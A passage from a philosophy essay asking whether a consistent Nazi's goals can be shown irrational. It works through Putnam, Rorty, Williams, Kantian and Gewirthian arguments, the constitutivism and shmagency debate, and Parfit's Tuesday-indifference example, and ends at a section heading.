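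Putnam also considered a Nazi who offers no justification and says only that he feels like doing what he does. Putnam called this man's conduct arbitrary.

Putnam called a goal irrational if accepting and pursuing it leads a person either to give "crazy and false arguments" for it, if he tries to justify it within our normal conceptual scheme, or to adopt an irrational scheme for describing morally relevant facts. He added that being a Nazi is bad because of what it leads a person to do, and that Karl's evil does not consist in his irrational view of the world. This seems right, because a prisoner's complaint about being sent to his death would be no weaker if Karl had described him accurately.

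### Bad arguments and bad goals

Putnam made two complaints about the Karl who claims to be in the right. Karl believes in a conspiracy that does not exist, and he has no good argument for his moral claim that "Aryans" ought to rule. Karl could correct the factual error and still maintain the moral claim. Putnam could then say only that Karl has no good argument for it.

But there is a reason for the factual errors. When someone says that one group may enslave another, ordinary listeners ask how the groups differ. Few will accept ancestry alone as an answer, so he adds that the second group is dangerous, dishonest, or unable to govern itself. He can replace any one of these stories with another, but if he gives up all of them, he has little left to say to people who don't already agree with him.

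Still, a person can have bad arguments for a good goal, as when a man founds a hospital because of his horoscope. Putnam's definition doesn't make this goal irrational, because other people can give good arguments for it. In Karl's case, Putnam claims that nobody could give good moral arguments for Nazi goals.

The obvious explanation for why nobody could argue well for these goals is that they are monstrous, and there are no good moral arguments for monstrous goals. If so, the arguments are bad because the goals are bad. A Humean can agree with this. She will say that Karl has reasoned badly about whether his goal is right, and that he could stop claiming it is right and still keep it.

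Karl may not believe his own arguments. A minister who invents a conspiracy to win support for a massacre may lie very skilfully. His lies are then an excellent means to his end, and he has no false belief about the people he slanders. Putnam's criticism applies to the sincere ideologue who believes his own propaganda, but not to the minister unless the lies begin to affect his own judgment.

We could read Putnam's definition as a claim about what usually happens. Smoking is unhealthy even though some smokers live to ninety-five. Similarly, a goal might be irrational because it usually makes the people who pursue it reason badly. This reading allows for exceptions like the minister, but it makes the argument depend on evidence about real people. It might also count some good goals as irrational. Parents who want their children to do well often overrate their talents and invent excuses for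 their failures, yet few people would call that goal irrational.

### "By our present lights"

Putnam wrote that a culture without ordinary moral notions would describe people inadequately "by our present lights". Karl can reply that he doesn't judge by our lights. He might say that "compassionate" is a flattering name for weakness and that his own vocabulary describes people accurately.

Critics can then accuse Putnam of arguing in a circle. He seems to say that Karl's values are bad because they give him a distorted picture of people, and that the picture is distorted because it reflects bad values. Putnam admitted that "inadequate" and "repulsive" express value judgments, but replied that nobody can choose a conceptual scheme without making some.

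Putnam's argument isn't circular, because he began with the judgment that Karl's goals are monstrous and argued from there that Karl's descriptions are faulty, and therefore that Karl is irrational. He never tried to prove that Karl is evil by showing that he is irrational. But the argument won't persuade anyone who doubts the initial judgment, as Karl does.

Putnam allowed that if another moral outlook were better than our present one, it might be wise to replace our concepts with its concepts, so he did not claim that our concepts are adequate because they are ours. People who stopped calling a slave "insolent" and began to say that he was standing up for himself described him better. We have to start from "our present lights", but we may discover that some of our own concepts distort what we see.

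Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, defended this way of reasoning by comparing it with science. Scientists choose between hypotheses partly by judging which is simpler, more coherent or more plausible, and he counted these standards as values too. We can't check independently whether theories chosen this way are true more often, because we would use the same standards to decide which were true. Even the claim that science has predicted better than religious authority or tradition rests on records that we trust by those standards. He remarked that if this is circular justification, "it is still justification enough for most of us" (page 32).

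The comparison shows that a critic can't reject Putnam's argument merely because it relies on values, unless he rejects physics as well. But a farmer who plants by the stars and a neighbour who plants by the weather forecast both want a harvest, and if one harvest fails, both can see which. Karl and his critics share no comparable aim when they argue about whether to call someone compassionate or weak. They do share some lesser aims, such as predicting what people will do, and Karl's vocabulary could lead him to wrong predictions that he would notice himself. That gives him a reason to describe people more accurately, but not to spare them.

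### Relativism

If we can judge Karl only by our own standards, a relativist may conclude that the judgment holds only for us. The American philosopher Richard Rorty moved partway toward this conclusion. As Putnam describes his view (pages 98 to 101), Rorty held that we can't step outside our own perspective to compare our ideas with reality, so we should talk about solidarity instead of objectivity. Our solutions to problems are then solutions by the standards of our own culture, which Rorty took to be liberal and European.

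Putnam agreed that nobody can compare his thoughts with things "as they are in themselves", but denied that Rorty's conclusion follows. A man can't observe the world after his death, yet he buys life insurance because he believes things will happen then. He can't compare his friends' experiences with his ideas about them either, but he still worries about their troubles. Solidarity itself makes no sense unless the people one stands with really exist.

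This is a good answer to someone who doubts whether our words ever describe anything outside themselves. It has little force against Karl, who agrees that his victims exist and suffer. He and his critics disagree about which concepts to use in describing the victims, and the victims' reality does not settle that by itself.

Bernard Williams defended a different kind of relativism, which Putnam also criticised (pages 40 to 42). Williams distinguished truths that don't depend on any particular point of view, which would appear in a perfected physics, from truths that hold only from some local perspective. He accepted that "Peter is cruel" can be true, but only within the outlook of some society. Putnam pointed out that Williams has to treat "grass is green" in a similar way, because the word "green" would not appear in a perfected physics. So Karl can't dismiss the statement that he is cruel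 as merely local unless he is willing to dismiss most of what he says about everyday things such as furniture, weather and food. Karl could answer that everyone with normal eyesight agrees about grass, while whole societies have disagreed about cruelty.

Putnam thought that agreement can't be the test of the right answer to a moral question. He was arguing against the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, who connected the right answer with what people would agree on in an ideal discussion. Putnam imagined a father who torments his child by teasing and says, when the child cries, that "he has to learn to take it" (page 127). Many people in the community are as obtuse as the father. They listen to one another patiently, and nobody manipulates anybody. They discuss endlessly whether the teasing is cruel without ever agreeing, but Putnam thought the father could still be cruel.

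The example helps Putnam against relativists, because it means that Karl's descriptions would be inadequate even if a society of Nazis accepted them. Its drawback is that Putnam had to call the father obtuse, or perhaps a little sadistic, to say what is wrong with his judgment, and someone that obtuse won't see why those words apply.

Putnam discussed how people can criticise a whole way of describing the world without first agreeing on its values. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, he held that we have learned from experience how to conduct an inquiry well (pages 104 to 110). People should be free to raise questions and objections, and rank should not protect anyone's opinion. Investigators should try things out, watch what follows, and treat every result as open to correction. He thought these rules apply to questions of value as much as to questions of fact. He also quoted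 William James's demand that we "listen to the cries of the wounded", since people who can't argue well may still be able to tell us that something hurts.

He did not apply these rules to Karl, but an institute of racial science that sacks anyone who reports unwelcome results, and never asks the people it classifies about their lives, breaks nearly all of them. We can therefore distrust its descriptions before we consider its aims. This is a better reply to the charge of circularity than an appeal to our present standards. But it works only against people who inquire badly. A careful interrogator who wants to find out exactly what his prisoners are like might follow the rules rather well.

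Mayer (2023), in *On Putnam's concept of practical rationality*, reports that about half of those who wrote on Putnam's 2002 book thought its main claim, that facts and values are entangled, was nothing new. Joseph Agassi, for example, asked whether anyone seriously opposed it. But Mayer also finds plenty of opponents, including Lars Bergström, John Goldthwait and Darlei Dall'Agnol, who defend a firm division between facts and values.

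If these defenders are right, Karl's descriptions can be accurate whatever his values are. But even if they are wrong, a Humean could accept that people's values guide their choice of concepts and that "cruel" both describes and condemns, but still hold that no final goal is irrational. To conclude from entanglement that Karl's goals are irrational, Putnam also has to show that Karl's concepts are worse than ours and that his goals are the reason.

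### The Nazi who makes no excuses

Suppose Karl stops defending himself and uses moral words as we do. He says that his prisoners are innocent, that the woman who hid them was brave and compassionate, and that what he is doing to them is cruel and unjust, but he is going to do it anyway. He offers no arguments, so he offers no crazy ones, and his descriptions match those of his critics.

Putnam's comparison with the scholar of chivalry doesn't fit Karl. The scholar has no practical use for the word "chivalrous", but Karl uses "compassionate" every day to work out who will be hiding people and which of his guards he should not leave alone with the prisoners. The concept plays a large part in how he lives, though not the same part it plays in a decent person's life.

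In the 2002 book, Putnam conceded that someone may know that an act is cruel, or even evil, and not be motivated to refrain from it (page 38). He still held that nobody could have learned a concept like cruelty without at some point sharing the ethical outlook behind it, and that using the concept well requires still being able to take up that outlook, at least in imagination. So he left room for a person who can see things as the compassionate do and remain unmoved, though how accurate such a person could be is disputed.

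If Karl is possible, pursuing Nazi goals does not lead everyone to argue badly or describe people badly. Putnam's definition would then fail to make the goals irrational, unless we read it as a claim about what usually happens. The remaining criticism is that Karl's conduct is arbitrary.

The charge of arbitrariness is serious, but it is not clearly a charge against Karl's reasoning. A woman who orders pistachio ice cream because she feels like it is being arbitrary too, and nobody minds. Karl gives the same reason for killing someone, and people object because a person who kills owes others a justification. This looks like a moral demand, and Karl knowingly refuses to meet it.

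Putnam might answer that reason itself requires a person to offer some justification for what he does when so much is at stake. But in Karl's choice, so much is at stake only for people he doesn't care about. Saying that he must care about them to be rational assumes what Putnam set out to show. And if we keep asking for reasons, we will eventually reach something that a person wants for no further reason, whether that person is good or is like Karl.

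### What Putnam kept and what he gave up

In 1981, Putnam thought that a true statement was roughly one that people would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions. He also held that values help determine what is rational to accept, so his account linked truth to values. In the later book he called this account of truth a mistake (pages 107 and 124). For example, there may be facts about the life of Moses that nobody will ever be able to establish, and perhaps nobody could verify that there is no intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, even if that is true.

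This change leaves the argument about Karl mostly intact, because the argument rests on the claim that a set of true statements can still be inadequate, as with the super-Benthamites. That claim doesn't depend on any account of truth. Putnam also kept a close connection between truth and justification in ethics. He wrote that if something is a good solution to a human problem, human beings must be able to recognise that it is (pages 108 and 109). On this view, moral truths could not be hidden from us as the facts about Moses may be.

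Putnam became more doubtful about the word "irrational". In the 2002 book's chapter on the rationality of preferences, he attacked von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom, which rules out options that a person can't compare. His example is Theresa, who is torn between a life of sensual pleasure and an ascetic religious life. If she chose pleasure, she would prefer lover A to the slightly plainer lover B. But she can't rank life with either against the religious life.

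Theresa hasn't decided, but she is not indifferent. If she thought the religious life exactly as good as life with A and exactly as good as life with B, she would have to think A and B equally good, and she doesn't. According to the axioms, being undecided in this way makes her irrational. A decision theorist can try to show why by offering her A and then replacing it with the religious life. She shouldn't complain, because she said she did not prefer A to the religious life. He then replaces the religious life with B, and again she shouldn't complain. In two steps, he has moved her from A to B, which she likes less.

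Putnam replies that Theresa has every right to complain at the first step. She wants a life she has chosen herself, and the decision theorist has given her neither a chosen life of pleasure nor a chosen religious life. When Putnam presented the example to an audience, an economist objected that this wish was itself irrational. The economist argued that either something in Theresa already settles her choice, in which case she has a preference she doesn't know about, or accidental influences will settle it, and she might as well toss a coin.

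Putnam answered that a coin can't give her what she wants, because she wants to act for reasons she finds convincing. He could toss a coin to decide whether to go to the cinema or stay at home and prepare his lecture, but not to decide whether to be convinced that turning up unprepared would be irresponsible.

Giving up completeness doesn't count against Karl's preferences, and Theresa's example may even make things harder for his critics. T. M. Scanlon objected that Theresa could see good reasons for both lives before choosing either. Putnam agreed that some choices are like that but thought hers was not, because accepting the reasons for the religious life as her own means rejecting the reasons for the life of pleasure as simply wrong (pages 166 and 167). A convert to Nazism could say the same about the reasons for his new life. Putnam would need to reply that people can still criticise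 a way of life after someone has adopted it, which he thought they could do by following Dewey's rules of inquiry.

Putnam also wrote that nobody can dismiss an end as irrational without already assuming that some ends are rational and others are not (page 93). The economist had made that assumption, applying his own values to Theresa and calling the result rationality. Karl's critics have to make sure they are not doing the same to him.

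In the same chapter, Putnam criticised Williams for restricting reasons to those a person could reach from his existing motives, and asked whether someone who completely lacks a good will is irrational. He said that people had fought over the words "rational" and "irrational" in so many debates that the question "may well be an empty one" (page 92). Twenty years earlier he had thought it worth establishing that some goals deserve to be called irrational, but now he seemed to think it mattered little. This does not amount to withdrawing the argument about Karl, which concerned a distorted view of people as well as a bad will.

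Putnam preferred to criticise people in more specific terms than "irrational". He suggested in a note (page 168) that if a man claims to value unselfishness but acts selfishly, we can say that his fault is selfishness, and we needn't add that he is irrational. That describes most wrongdoers better, including a Karl who claims to be just. But a Karl who has never claimed to value justice or kindness can agree that he is unjust and cruel, and Putnam's note gives us nothing further to say about his reasoning.

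## The view that an evil will contradicts itself

Kantians think that Karl contradicts himself merely by acting. The agent with reversed preferences satisfied every axiom of consistent choice, but Kantians reply that the axioms leave out commitments that everyone who acts for a reason takes on. An evil agent relies on these commitments when he plans for himself but violates them in how he treats others.

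If this is right, Karl's fault is an inconsistency, and he needn't have any false beliefs about the world. He may know exactly who his victims are and how much they suffer. He would be like Jo, who intends a murder but not the means to it, except that Jo can become consistent by picking up the cleaver. On the Kantian view, Karl can't give up the commitments that come with acting while he acts, so he can become consistent only by giving up his goal.

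### Kant's test on a murder

In Kant's ethics, a maxim is the principle on which a person acts. A complete maxim includes both what the person will do and why. Kant's Formula of Universal Law, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), permits people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as laws for everyone. A maxim fails if a world in which everyone acted on it would be incoherent, which Kantians call a contradiction in conception. It also fails if such a world would be coherent but nobody could will it without their will conflicting with itself, which Kantians call a contradiction in the will.

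Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises. Philosophers disagree about where the contradiction lies. Korsgaard (1985) argued in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* that the man's maxim would defeat its own purpose, because he wills to get money by making a promise and also wills a world in which promises like his get nobody any money.

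Murder is a harder case because killing someone doesn't depend on his trust. Korsgaard imagined a man who is second in line for a job and kills the successful candidate. Killing would still work even if everyone did the same. But the murderer wants to keep the job, and if everyone killed for jobs, somebody would soon kill him for his. Korsgaard held that wanting something includes wanting to be secure in having it, so this maxim defeats its own purpose too. McCarty, in *About the Groundwork*, objects that the example works only because a job depends on social conventions. If the murderer wanted a natural object, he could will that everyone kill for such things without this kind of contradiction, though that world would be terrible to live in.

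Now suppose the man kills his rival out of hatred. He only wants the rival dead and doesn't need to keep anything afterwards. If everyone killed the people they hated, each killer would still get what he wanted. Korsgaard conceded that it is difficult to find the required contradiction here. She thought Kant had designed his theory for people who make exceptions for themselves, and that it was less helpful when someone has "a diseased purpose". She added that another of Kant's principles, the Formula of Humanity, which tells us never to treat a person merely as a means, deals with such cases easily. But a critic who relies on this principle against the hater has to show that reason requires the hater to accept it.

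Barbara Herman looked for a contradiction in the will instead. Her example is a man who kills whenever he needs to to get what he wants. We can conceive of a world in which everyone does this, since Hobbes described one. But a person who wills anything must also will what he needs to go on acting, and that includes not being killed whenever it suits someone else. This argument also applies to the hater, who has to stay alive to carry out his plans.

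Herman worried that a contradiction in the will proves too little to rule out killing. Kant connected such contradictions with duties such as helping others, which leave people some freedom about when to fulfil them. She asked whether, if we may sometimes not help, we may also sometimes kill. Kleingeld (2018), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, answered with the example of a brother and sister who are both medical students. The sister has made it her principle to help people, but spends a week alone studying for her exams and helps nobody. Her brother has made it his principle never to help. If an injured hiker knocked on his door, he would ignore her, and if the knocking annoyed him, he would kill her. Kant allows only what the sister does, because he tells people to act only on maxims that pass the test. Nobody may ever act on a maxim that fails, whichever contradiction it produces.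 This removes Herman's worry, though Kleingeld assumes that the killer's maxim produces a contradiction in the will and doesn't try to prove it.

Karl could challenge that assumption. His maxim is to kill the members of one group, not whoever is in his way. If everyone acted on it, Karl would be safe and would have the world he is working for. Asked what should happen if he turned out to belong to the group himself, he may answer that he should die too. The British philosopher R. M. Hare called such a man a fanatic, and admitted that asking him to put himself in his victims' place might not move him.

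A Kantian can reply that Karl has not yet given a proper maxim. Korsgaard made this point about a maxim of killing babies who weigh less than six pounds, which leaves out why anyone would think a baby's weight is a reason to kill it. Karl must likewise explain why membership of the group matters. If he says its members are dangerous, his critics can examine the evidence. But if he says only that he hates them, he has the kind of purpose that Korsgaard found difficult.

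Failing Kant's test is also not the same as being inconsistent. Karl can say that he wills his own killings but does not will that anyone else kill. Korsgaard herself stressed that a contradiction in the universal version of a maxim doesn't prove that the maxim contradicts itself. Kantians therefore have to explain why Karl must be able to will his maxim for everyone.

Their explanation begins with freedom. In Korsgaard's version (*How We Can Be Free*, 2024), a person deciding what to do has to think of his decision as his own, and not as the effect of something outside his will. But a will brings things about, so it must work by some law. If nothing outside the will can supply this law, the will must supply it for itself. No particular purpose can determine the law's content, so the only remaining requirement is that it have the form of a law, which means that it must hold universally.

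Even if Karl must act on some general law, it isn't obvious that the law must take account of other people. A consistent egoist follows a law that covers his whole life but nobody else's. Korsgaard admitted in her earlier lectures that Kant's argument leaves this possibility open, and she gave a separate argument that the law must take account of everyone else.

### Evil for its own sake

In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), Kant claimed that even the most wicked person never rebels against the moral law by renouncing it. Everyone recognises the law and also wants to satisfy his own desires, and whether he is good or evil depends on which he puts first. An evil person obeys the law only as far as his desires allow, so he may behave well for years. Kant's example is someone who tells the truth because it saves him the trouble of keeping his lies consistent.

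Kant thought that only a devil could adopt "evil as evil" as his motive. Animal desires alone can't explain human evil, because we aren't to blame for having them. But he also thought it wrong to explain it by a faculty of reason not bound by the moral law. The moral law applies to a free will as causal laws apply to physical events, so a free agent exempt from it would be a cause that worked by no law.

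Kant acknowledged that people can be malicious, and he mentioned travellers' reports of cruelty that benefited nobody. A man who enjoys hurting people and puts this pleasure above the moral law fits Kant's description of evil. Kant excluded only the satanic figure, who does something because it is wrong.

If Kant was right, the sadist and Karl are both inconsistent, because they recognise a law with authority over all their purposes and yet treat it as something they may override. But Putnam's description of Karl includes no such recognition, and Kant simply attributed it to everyone. The philosopher John Silber thought Auschwitz showed that Kant's account of evil was inadequate. Kant's defenders answer that he was describing the structure of any human will, so no crime could refute him. But by the same reasoning, they can't cite a murderer's bad conscience as evidence that Kant was right.

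### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that Karl must accept a moral principle even if he has never recognised one. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he started from what anyone who acts must think about himself:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard the purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and a basic level of well-being to achieve them, so I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
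3. I must therefore hold that other people ought not to take them from me, which is to say that I have a right to them.
4. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every agent with purposes therefore has the same right.

Gewirth called the resulting principle the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires all agents to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. He claimed that anyone who rejects the principle contradicts the fact that they are an agent, but he did not claim to have proved that such rights exist independently of what agents think.

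Karl might accept that he has rights but say that he has them as an "Aryan", so his victims have none. Gewirth answered that Karl would then have to agree that he would lose his rights if he discovered that he had a Jewish grandmother. But after the discovery he would still have purposes and need freedom to pursue them, so he would have to keep claiming that freedom. His ancestry therefore can't be the reason for his claim. This is a good objection to Karl's racial theory, and it requires no argument about biology.

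However, this argument works only if Karl has to claim a right at all, and most critics reject the step from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player needs to protect her king and will do whatever the rules allow to save it, but she doesn't think her opponent ought not to attack it. Karl could think about his freedom the same way. He could fight anyone who tries to take it, without believing that they are doing anything wrong.

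Gewirth replied that if Karl denies that others ought to leave him free, he accepts that they may take his freedom away, which contradicts his belief that he must have it. But "I must have it" may mean only that his plans will fail without it, and Karl can believe that while accepting that other people have every reason to make his plans fail.

Andrew Chitty raised a related objection, and Beyleveld and Bos replied to it in *The Foundational Role of the Principal of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth's Argument*. According to Chitty, Karl claims his rights on grounds of self-interest, so the claim has force only from his own point of view. If he generalises it, he must admit that a prisoner has, from her point of view, equally good grounds to demand her freedom, but he needn't admit that her demand gives him a reason to unlock the door.

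Beyleveld and Bos answer by basing the argument on the means-end principle. Karl accepts that principle simply because he is an agent, whatever his interests are. He then has to want his freedom on a ground that he shares with his prisoner. This improves the argument, but Karl can still say that the shared ground gives each of them a reason to fight for his or her own freedom.

Beyleveld (1991) reviewed all the criticisms that philosophers had made of Gewirth's argument and concluded that they had misunderstood its method and logic. Twenty years later, in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, Beyleveld (2011) acknowledged that scepticism was still widespread. He argued more modestly that people who already believe human beings are equal in dignity and rights must interpret human rights according to Gewirth's principle, if the first and least controversial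 stage of Gewirth's argument is sound. This could matter a great deal to a judge, but it doesn't apply to Karl, who doesn't believe that human beings are equal.

Gewirth's argument has an advantage over Kant's test because it doesn't depend on the agent's purpose. It should apply equally to a man who kills from hatred and one who kills for a job. If the step to rights worked, a torturer would contradict himself by claiming the freedom to torture while denying his victim any freedom.

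### Korsgaard on means and ends

Humeans agree that Karl should take effective means to his ends. Korsgaard argued in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that this requirement can't stand alone. Suppose a man wants to have a bad tooth fixed but stays home because he is afraid of the drill. If his end is whatever he wants most at the time, his end was to avoid the drill, and he achieved it. We can say that he failed only if he still had reason to have the tooth fixed when his fear was stronger. For that, he must have done more than want it fixed. Korsgaard concluded that people need principles for adopting ends, because without them no one could be required to take the means.

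In her later paper, Korsgaard adds that the principle of taking the means to one's ends does not depend on having any particular end. "You ought to exercise" applies only to people who want to be healthy or have some similar aim, but every rational agent must take the means to the ends he wills. A Humean who accepts this already believes in one unconditional requirement of reason, so he can't object to moral requirements merely because they are unconditional.

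But a Humean can explain the man's failure without a principle for choosing good ends. His behaviour conflicts with his decision to have his tooth fixed, and such a conflict can arise whether the end is a healthy tooth or a massacre. Korsgaard may be right that adopting an end is different from having a strong desire, but Karl has adopted his end and does not waver from it.

### From one's own humanity to everyone's

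Korsgaard's argument for moral requirements starts from the fact that people can think about their desires. An animal acts on a strong impulse, but a person can stop and ask whether the impulse gives her a reason to act. Korsgaard thinks the person answers by considering who she takes herself to be. A teacher who wants to go home early may stay to help a pupil because she values being a good teacher. Korsgaard calls such a description of oneself a practical identity.

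People can lose or abandon most of these identities. The teacher, for example, could retire and stop caring about teaching. But she needs at least one identity, because otherwise nothing would count as a reason for her to do one thing rather than another. She needs reasons because she is human, meaning a creature who reflects on what to do. Korsgaard concluded that the teacher implicitly values her own humanity when she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons.

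To extend the argument to other people, Korsgaard argued that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. Suppose a man is tormenting a stranger, who asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. Korsgaard thinks the man would resent it rather than merely dislike it, because he would think his tormentor had a reason to stop. That reason would come from his being human, and the stranger is human too. If the man understands the question, he can't treat the stranger's words as mere noise, and he has to recognise a reason to stop.

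So Karl would be inconsistent if he valued humanity in himself, as he must in order to act, but refused to value it in his victims. Korsgaard needs this argument because she does not think that the victims' pain is a reason independently of what agents must accept. Her view is a form of constructivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines as denying that normative facts exist independently of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. If Karl doesn't have to value humanity in general, she can't argue instead that he has overlooked independent facts about value.

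Karl will probably resist the claim that he values his own humanity. He values being German, and if Korsgaard asks him why that matters, he will talk about blood and history, not about a reflective creature's need for some identity. Decent people often answer similarly. A mother who looks after her son thinks he matters, and she would find it odd to hear that she cares for him because she needs to be somebody. Korsgaard can reply that she is describing what the mother's commitments presuppose, not what the mother has in mind. But the mother may say that her reasons come from her son's value and have nothing to do with her need for an identity.

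### The Mafioso and Caligula

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who commented on Korsgaard's lectures, imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour that he has thought about and endorses. When his role requires him to do something hideous, he may feel tempted to avoid it, but he reminds himself who he is and does it. Cohen argued that if people give themselves obligations by reflecting and endorsing, the Mafioso has an obligation to do the hideous thing.

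Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso does, in a sense, have an obligation. She thought that his feeling of obligation is real and that it would be too easy to deny it. But she argued that he also has a deeper obligation to stop being a Mafioso, which he misses because he stops reflecting too early. If he went on asking why it matters that he is strong and keeps his word, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. That would commit him to valuing humanity in everyone, and he would have to give up his role.

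The reply admittedly works only if the argument from the value of one's own humanity to the value of everyone's works. If that argument fails, the Mafioso can reflect for as long as he likes and keep his code. Korsgaard has also conceded that he is under some obligation to kill, which many people will find harder to accept than the Humean view that he merely makes no mistake of reason. Karl is in the same position if he feels bound by an oath to his leader. On Korsgaard's account, he then has an obligation to murder and a deeper one to abandon the role that requires it.

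Gibbard used his coherent Caligula against the claim that consistent reflection leads to morality. Caligula can accept that he values his own humanity and that each victim values hers. He can even accept that everyone has a reason to protect themselves. These beliefs are consistent with each other and with torturing people. If a victim asks how he would like to be tortured, he may say that he would hate it and try to escape, but would not expect his torturer to see any reason to stop.

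Korsgaard has to answer that Caligula is wrong to think of reasons as private. In later work, she argued that nobody can make a plan on that assumption. If Caligula decides today to hold a torture session tomorrow, he expects his present reasons to count for his future self. So he already treats reasons as shareable between points of view, and she thinks he can't then disregard other people's reasons.

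Caligula needs his later self to carry out his plans, and he can expect that self to want the same things, or at least to remember having decided on them. He has no such connection with his victims and needs them only to suffer. To show that he is inconsistent, Korsgaard would have to show that someone who treats his present reasons as reasons for his later self must also treat a stranger's reasons as reasons for himself.

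### Could Karl decline to be an agent?

Both Gewirth and Korsgaard try to derive moral requirements from what it is to act. This strategy is a form of constitutivism, the view that certain norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. In 2006, the philosopher David Enoch raised what has become the standard objection to it. Anyone who plays chess must aim at checkmate, but a person can still ask why she should play chess and not a similar game with a different aim. In the same way, someone might admit that he can't count as an agent without accepting certain norms, and say that he is happy to be a "shmagent", someone who is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever commits agents to the norms. Enoch argued that constitutivists would need to give this person a reason to be an agent, and that they can't do so with their theory.

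The usual reply is that people can stop playing chess but can't stop being agents to decide whether to be agents. Deciding is something agents do, so anyone who raises the question is already an agent. In *New Shmagency Worries* (2019), Leffler agrees that an agent would defeat himself by trying to become a shmagent, but objects that the reply overlooks a shmagent who has never been an agent and is considering whether to become one.

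Other defenders deny that they must give a reason to be an agent. Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that the nature of agency can give agents authoritative reasons even if they have no reason to be agents. A daughter, for example, may have reasons to visit her father although she had no reason to become his daughter. Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), thinks philosophers on both sides have overestimated the objection because they misunderstood where the norm gets its authority. Beyleveld defends Gewirth's method in *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, holding that a principle binds an agent categorically if he can't understand himself as an agent without accepting it.

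These replies may answer Enoch, but they don't show that the norms of agency include moral ones. Karl doesn't want to be a shmagent. He gives orders, changes plans that aren't working and takes pride in what he achieves. He would deny that respect for his victims is part of acting. The same is true of a malicious agent, who may need great patience and self-control to hurt someone as he intends.

Constitutivists also have to explain how evil action is possible. If following moral principles is part of acting, Karl may seem not to be acting at all when he breaks them, and then nobody could blame him. Korsgaard holds that conforming to both the means-end principle and Kant's moral principle is constitutive of action. She avoids the difficulty by saying that a defective action can still be an action, as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. A leaking roof is a defect because people build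 houses for shelter, but it is harder to say what a well-planned massacre fails to do as an action, unless respecting other people is already part of the standard for action.

Recent work has concentrated on what such a standard could be. Some philosophers hold that people act for what they see as good, and others object that people sometimes don't. *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities* (Fix, 2026) suggests that the claim can survive these apparent counterexamples if it describes a capacity and the exceptions are odd exercises of it. A Kantian could try to treat Karl's crimes in the same way, as odd exercises of a capacity that people normally exercise with respect for others. But she would need a reason to call respect normal, other than that this would exclude Karl.

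Aristotelians have long judged living things by the standards of their kind, as a forester calls an oak with shallow roots a poor oak. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism is a version of this approach in new terminology. If so, Karl could be a defective agent, as the oak is a defective oak, without contradicting himself. Kantians would then have to find the contradiction somewhere else or give up their distinctive claim that an evil will contradicts itself.

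Judging which agents are defective also calls for caution. Paakkunainen (2026), in *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, argues that prejudices about disability distort people's ideas of excellent human agency, and may prevent them from seeing that some disabled ways of acting are compatible with it. The Nazis murdered disabled people whom they considered defective. A philosopher who calls Karl defective surely has better grounds than they had, but she has to explain how she can tell a defect from something her own culture has taught her to look down on.

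## The view that an evil goal is a mistake about value

Hermann Göring believed that he owned a Vermeer, but the picture was a forgery by Han van Meegeren. His belief was false even though it was consistent with everything else he thought. On the value-based view, Karl may be similarly mistaken in thinking that something is worth pursuing when it isn't. He can make this mistake without contradicting himself, whereas Kantians say that he does contradict himself.

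This view depends on two claims. The first is that some things are worth wanting or avoiding regardless of what anyone wants, since otherwise there is nothing for Karl to be wrong about. The second, which philosophers call the guise of the good, is that wanting something involves taking it to be good. Without it, Karl could want a massacre and have no opinion about its value. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other, so each needs its own defence.

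### Agony on a Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) looked for desires that are irrational even though they don't rest on a false belief. He was careful not to count too many desires as irrational. He didn't think it irrational to love cold showers or to hate the squeak of chalk. He borrowed from Thomas Nagel the example of wanting there to be parsley on the moon, and called it an excellent whim. He thought that even a couple who want to die at the height of ecstasy may have a reason to, because their ecstasy will otherwise fade.

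Parfit thought preferences between pains were a better target for the charge of irrationality. His example is a man who cares equally about all his future experiences, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. This man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. He isn't doing penance or trying to toughen himself. Parfit called his pattern of concern irrational because the fact that the agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

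The man's preferences can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms when he makes his plans on a Sunday. If he is irrational even then, consistent preferences and true beliefs are not enough to make a person rational, so the Humean view is false.

Parfit added cases that are closer to ordinary life. One man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later, so he would rather have three weeks of pain in thirteen months than two weeks of pain in eleven. Caring less about distant pains may be defensible, but it is hard to see why a pain should suddenly count half as much because it comes in week 53. Another man gives generously to the victims of any fire or flood within a mile of his house but cares little about people a quarter of a mile further out. Parfit thought this irrational too. Yet he wrote that a complete lack of concern for others,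 "though deplorable, may not be irrational".

The test therefore gives odd results for evil goals. Nazi regulations of 1935 generally counted a person with three Jewish grandparents as a Jew and a person with only two as of mixed blood. If ancestry is as arbitrary as a distance of one mile, Karl is irrational to let so much depend on one grandparent. He will answer that ancestry is nothing like distance and offer a theory about blood, which his critics can examine. But a man who wanted everybody to suffer equally would draw no line, so he would pass the test.

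### Street's defence of the Tuesday man

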